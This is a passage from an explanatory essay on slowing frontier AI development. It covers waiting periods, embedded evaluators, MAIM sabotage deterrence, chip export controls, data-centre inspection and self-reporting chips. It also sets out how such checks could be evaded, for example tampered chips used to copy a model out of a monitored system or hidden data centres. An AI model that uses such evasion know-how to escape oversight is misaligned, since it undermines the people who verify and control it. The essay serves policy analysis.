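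An embedded evaluator could check the company's records to see whether its research programs had used the new model. The evaluator would have a harder time noticing a researcher who asked the model for an idea and then typed it out by hand. The rule could probably stop thousands of AI agents from doing research around the clock, which matters most, even if it couldn't stop every researcher from consulting the model.

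The US government is not ready to run this system. Ferguson notes that the White House asked Congress in March not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The centre that tests models for the government has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. In June Trump signed an order that asks, but does not require, companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

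Companies and state politicians have proposed other ways to slow down. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading laboratories to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify, without waiting for a law. Later that month, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, and want companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. But no new law had passed by 2 December. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and fears that politicians will rush to adopt a flawed version.

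### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that they would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

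If tests and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion but 40% at one earning $50 million. A law could exempt small companies, but a new competitor would face the full cost just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders.

Sacks's objection is weaker against the waiting period. That rule would restrict the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models and the most to gain from using them in research. A business that adapts an existing model to process invoices is not building a leading model. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of safeguards. That danger is real, but Sacks would have a much better case if lawmakers extended the rules to such models.

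The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raised a related problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay. He asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The November plan partly addresses this concern by giving the final decision to the government. It would also leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be more likely to ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

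### Threatening sabotage

An American law can't bind a Chinese company. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that governments could restrain each other without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. This threat is meant to deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought data centres were already vulnerable enough to make this deterrence the default. They suggested making it safer by explaining the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

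MAIM does not require governments to trust each other, and it gives each a reason to let the other see that its projects are harmless. But critics say MAIM leaves unclear what would justify an attack. The trigger would be progress inside a computer, which is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, and rivals may see only a large building that uses a lot of electricity. Hardly any single improvement would seem worth a war, but a government that waits for an unmistakable danger may act too late.

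The threat of sabotage is also hard to prove. A government that shows it can disrupt a data centre tells the defenders what to repair, but if it keeps the ability secret, its rival may not be deterred. Some training runs fail on their own, and an engineer who expects sabotage might mistake a software fault for it.

Critics also fear that an attack would escalate. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. Neither attack started a war, but neither target belonged to a nuclear power. A closer comparison is China's nuclear program, whose sites the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking. They asked what Moscow thought of the idea but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

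Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and did not respond militarily. So sabotage can stay limited, but it may gain only a short delay. It also encourages concealment. After the Osirak attack, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret nuclear programme. If governments hid data centres for the same reason, an agreement to inspect them would be much harder to reach.

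### Denying a rival chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and also restricts sales of the machines that make them. These controls don't require China's agreement, but they do depend on help from the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. American policy has been unsteady. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows that politicians were still arguing over the controls in September 2026.

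The security argument for restricting chips is that a country with fewer of them trains weaker models and runs fewer copies. In a May 2026 statement quoted by Ferguson, Anthropic said that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, and that it wanted the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from this policy, but the link between chips and capability is well established.

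Ferguson worries about how this looks to China's leaders. He compares it to America's atomic monopoly of the late 1940s, and doubts that today's American leaders would be as restrained as President Truman. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. He thinks China might move to control the island without invading it, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on its imports. The United States would then have to decide whether to risk war over who collects those duties.

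Chip controls on China could help provoke a war, as the American oil embargo on Japan did in 1941. The United States cut off oil sales that summer to stop Japan's expansion in Asia. Japan bought most of its oil from America, and its leaders decided to seize other supplies and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. China is under much less pressure, since it makes some chips of its own and its economy can run without the best ones. It also wanted Taiwan long before AI became a concern. Taking the island might not secure the chips either, because the factories there depend on foreign parts and engineers. Chip controls are therefore more likely to add to China's reasons for acting than to cause a war by themselves.

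China can also retaliate without using force. It has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, though it suspended the ban about a year later.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A large training run needs so many chips that it is hard to hide. An Nvidia chip of the type common in 2023 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that. In 100 days, 100,000 of these chips would do about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations. The same work would take 1,000 chips 27 years. The 100,000 chips and their cooling would use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

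Inspectors could start at the chip factories, recording each chip's serial number and where it went. At a data centre, they could count the chips and compare the centre's electricity use with the work it had declared. To check what the chips had been doing, inspectors could rerun a random part of the training record and see whether they got the same result. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this method in 2023. Its drawback is that the records would reveal a good deal about how a company builds its models.

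Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate, without learning all the factory's secrets. Inspectors checking limits on AI could likewise stay outside a data centre and measure its electricity use and data traffic, though they would learn less than the missile inspectors did.

Any limit based on computing power would also need regular revision. If better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 two years from now. Chips already smuggled into China will also be missing from any official register. Export controls may make chips harder to count, because they give Chinese buyers a reason to hide what they own.

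### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware could perform some of the checks that inspectors would otherwise make. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that would sit with each AI chip inside a sealed case. The processor could prove what the chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself. A simpler version would only report the chip's location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location reporting for exported chips, and Amodei supports the bill, according to Mowshowitz.

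China would worry that an American processor contained a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both blocs would still have to trust the sealed case, unless they put one bloc's case inside the other's.

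Someone might also tamper with the chips at the factory, so inspectors would take apart a random sample. If they examine a fraction p of all chips, and a cheat has tampered with n chips, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to a sample of one chip in 1,000, with invented examples of what a cheat might want.

| What the cheat wants to do | Chips needed | Chance of being caught |
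|---|---|---|
| Copy a powerful model out of the system | 1 | 0.1% |
| Run a model in a forbidden way on one server | 8 | 0.8% |
| Run many copies of it | 1,000 | 63% |
| Train a very large model | 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

Aarne and Petrie accept that their system would not stop someone from using a few chips outside it, but they think it could control the most powerful models. They expect governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly, while a highly reliable one would take longer. The system is still a proposal, and millions of ordinary AI chips are already in use.

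### Why deployed systems are harder to check

The table also shows why checking a training run is easier than checking what a finished model does. Training a very large model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, but anyone who has the finished model can run a copy on a single server. Inspectors of a training run also have a fairly simple question to answer, which is how much computing the company used. Judging whether a deployed system is dangerous is harder because that depends on its instructions, its data, the tools it can use and what people do with its advice.

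A stock exchange can count the orders a firm sends, but the orders don't show which model suggested them. A government could require the firms it regulates to name the models they use, but it can't require this of a fund in a rival country.

There is even less evidence about public opinion. A persuasive model can run on a laptop, so limits on large data centres would not stop propaganda. Investigators can sometimes link fake accounts to one operator, but a government can deny that the operator works for it.

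In war, a rival could inspect a drone's wreckage but would rarely find out who approved the attack. Armies will not show an enemy their targeting software, since the enemy would learn how to fool it. Even if they did, engineers could change the software the next day. A chip can prove that it is running the file inspectors approved, because any change to the file changes its digital fingerprint. But soldiers can use an approved program badly, and an army that updates its software every few weeks would need constant inspection.

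The limits that are easiest to verify would do little about AI already in use. Even a perfectly enforced cap on training, for example, would not have kept an old record of an Iranian school off a target list. A cap would slow the arrival of more capable systems and give armies and regulators more time to learn to use the ones they have.

### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

Many officials and company leaders think limits would mainly help China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over". Amodei rejects a full pause partly for the same reason.

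The strength of this objection depends on how long the restraint lasts. With a lead of six to 12 months, the United States would still be ahead after a waiting period that might cause a two-month delay, even if China kept going at full speed. A five-month delay could use up most of that lead. The slowdown of several years that Lifland wants would probably require an agreement with China.

American restraint would probably slow China somewhat too. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones. If they do, slower American progress would leave them less to learn from.

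The opposing view is that racing leaves every country worse off than restraint would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base this on the risk of losing control of AI. Ferguson adds a financial argument: the United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and forecasts suggest that the interest bill will be twice the defence budget by 2036. He also thinks a more antagonistic America makes a Chinese attack more likely, so the United States could win the race and still be less safe. But these arguments do not show that restraint by one side would be enough. If China raced on alone, the United States would still face much of the danger and might lose its lead.

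Chip controls lengthen America's lead and so let it slow down alone for longer, but they also make China more suspicious of any deal the United States proposes. Amodei wants both the controls and a treaty. A possible compromise would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. The United States could sell China more chips if they came with reporting hardware that both countries had helped design. This would require the United States to accept a smaller lead and China to let foreigners check its data centres.
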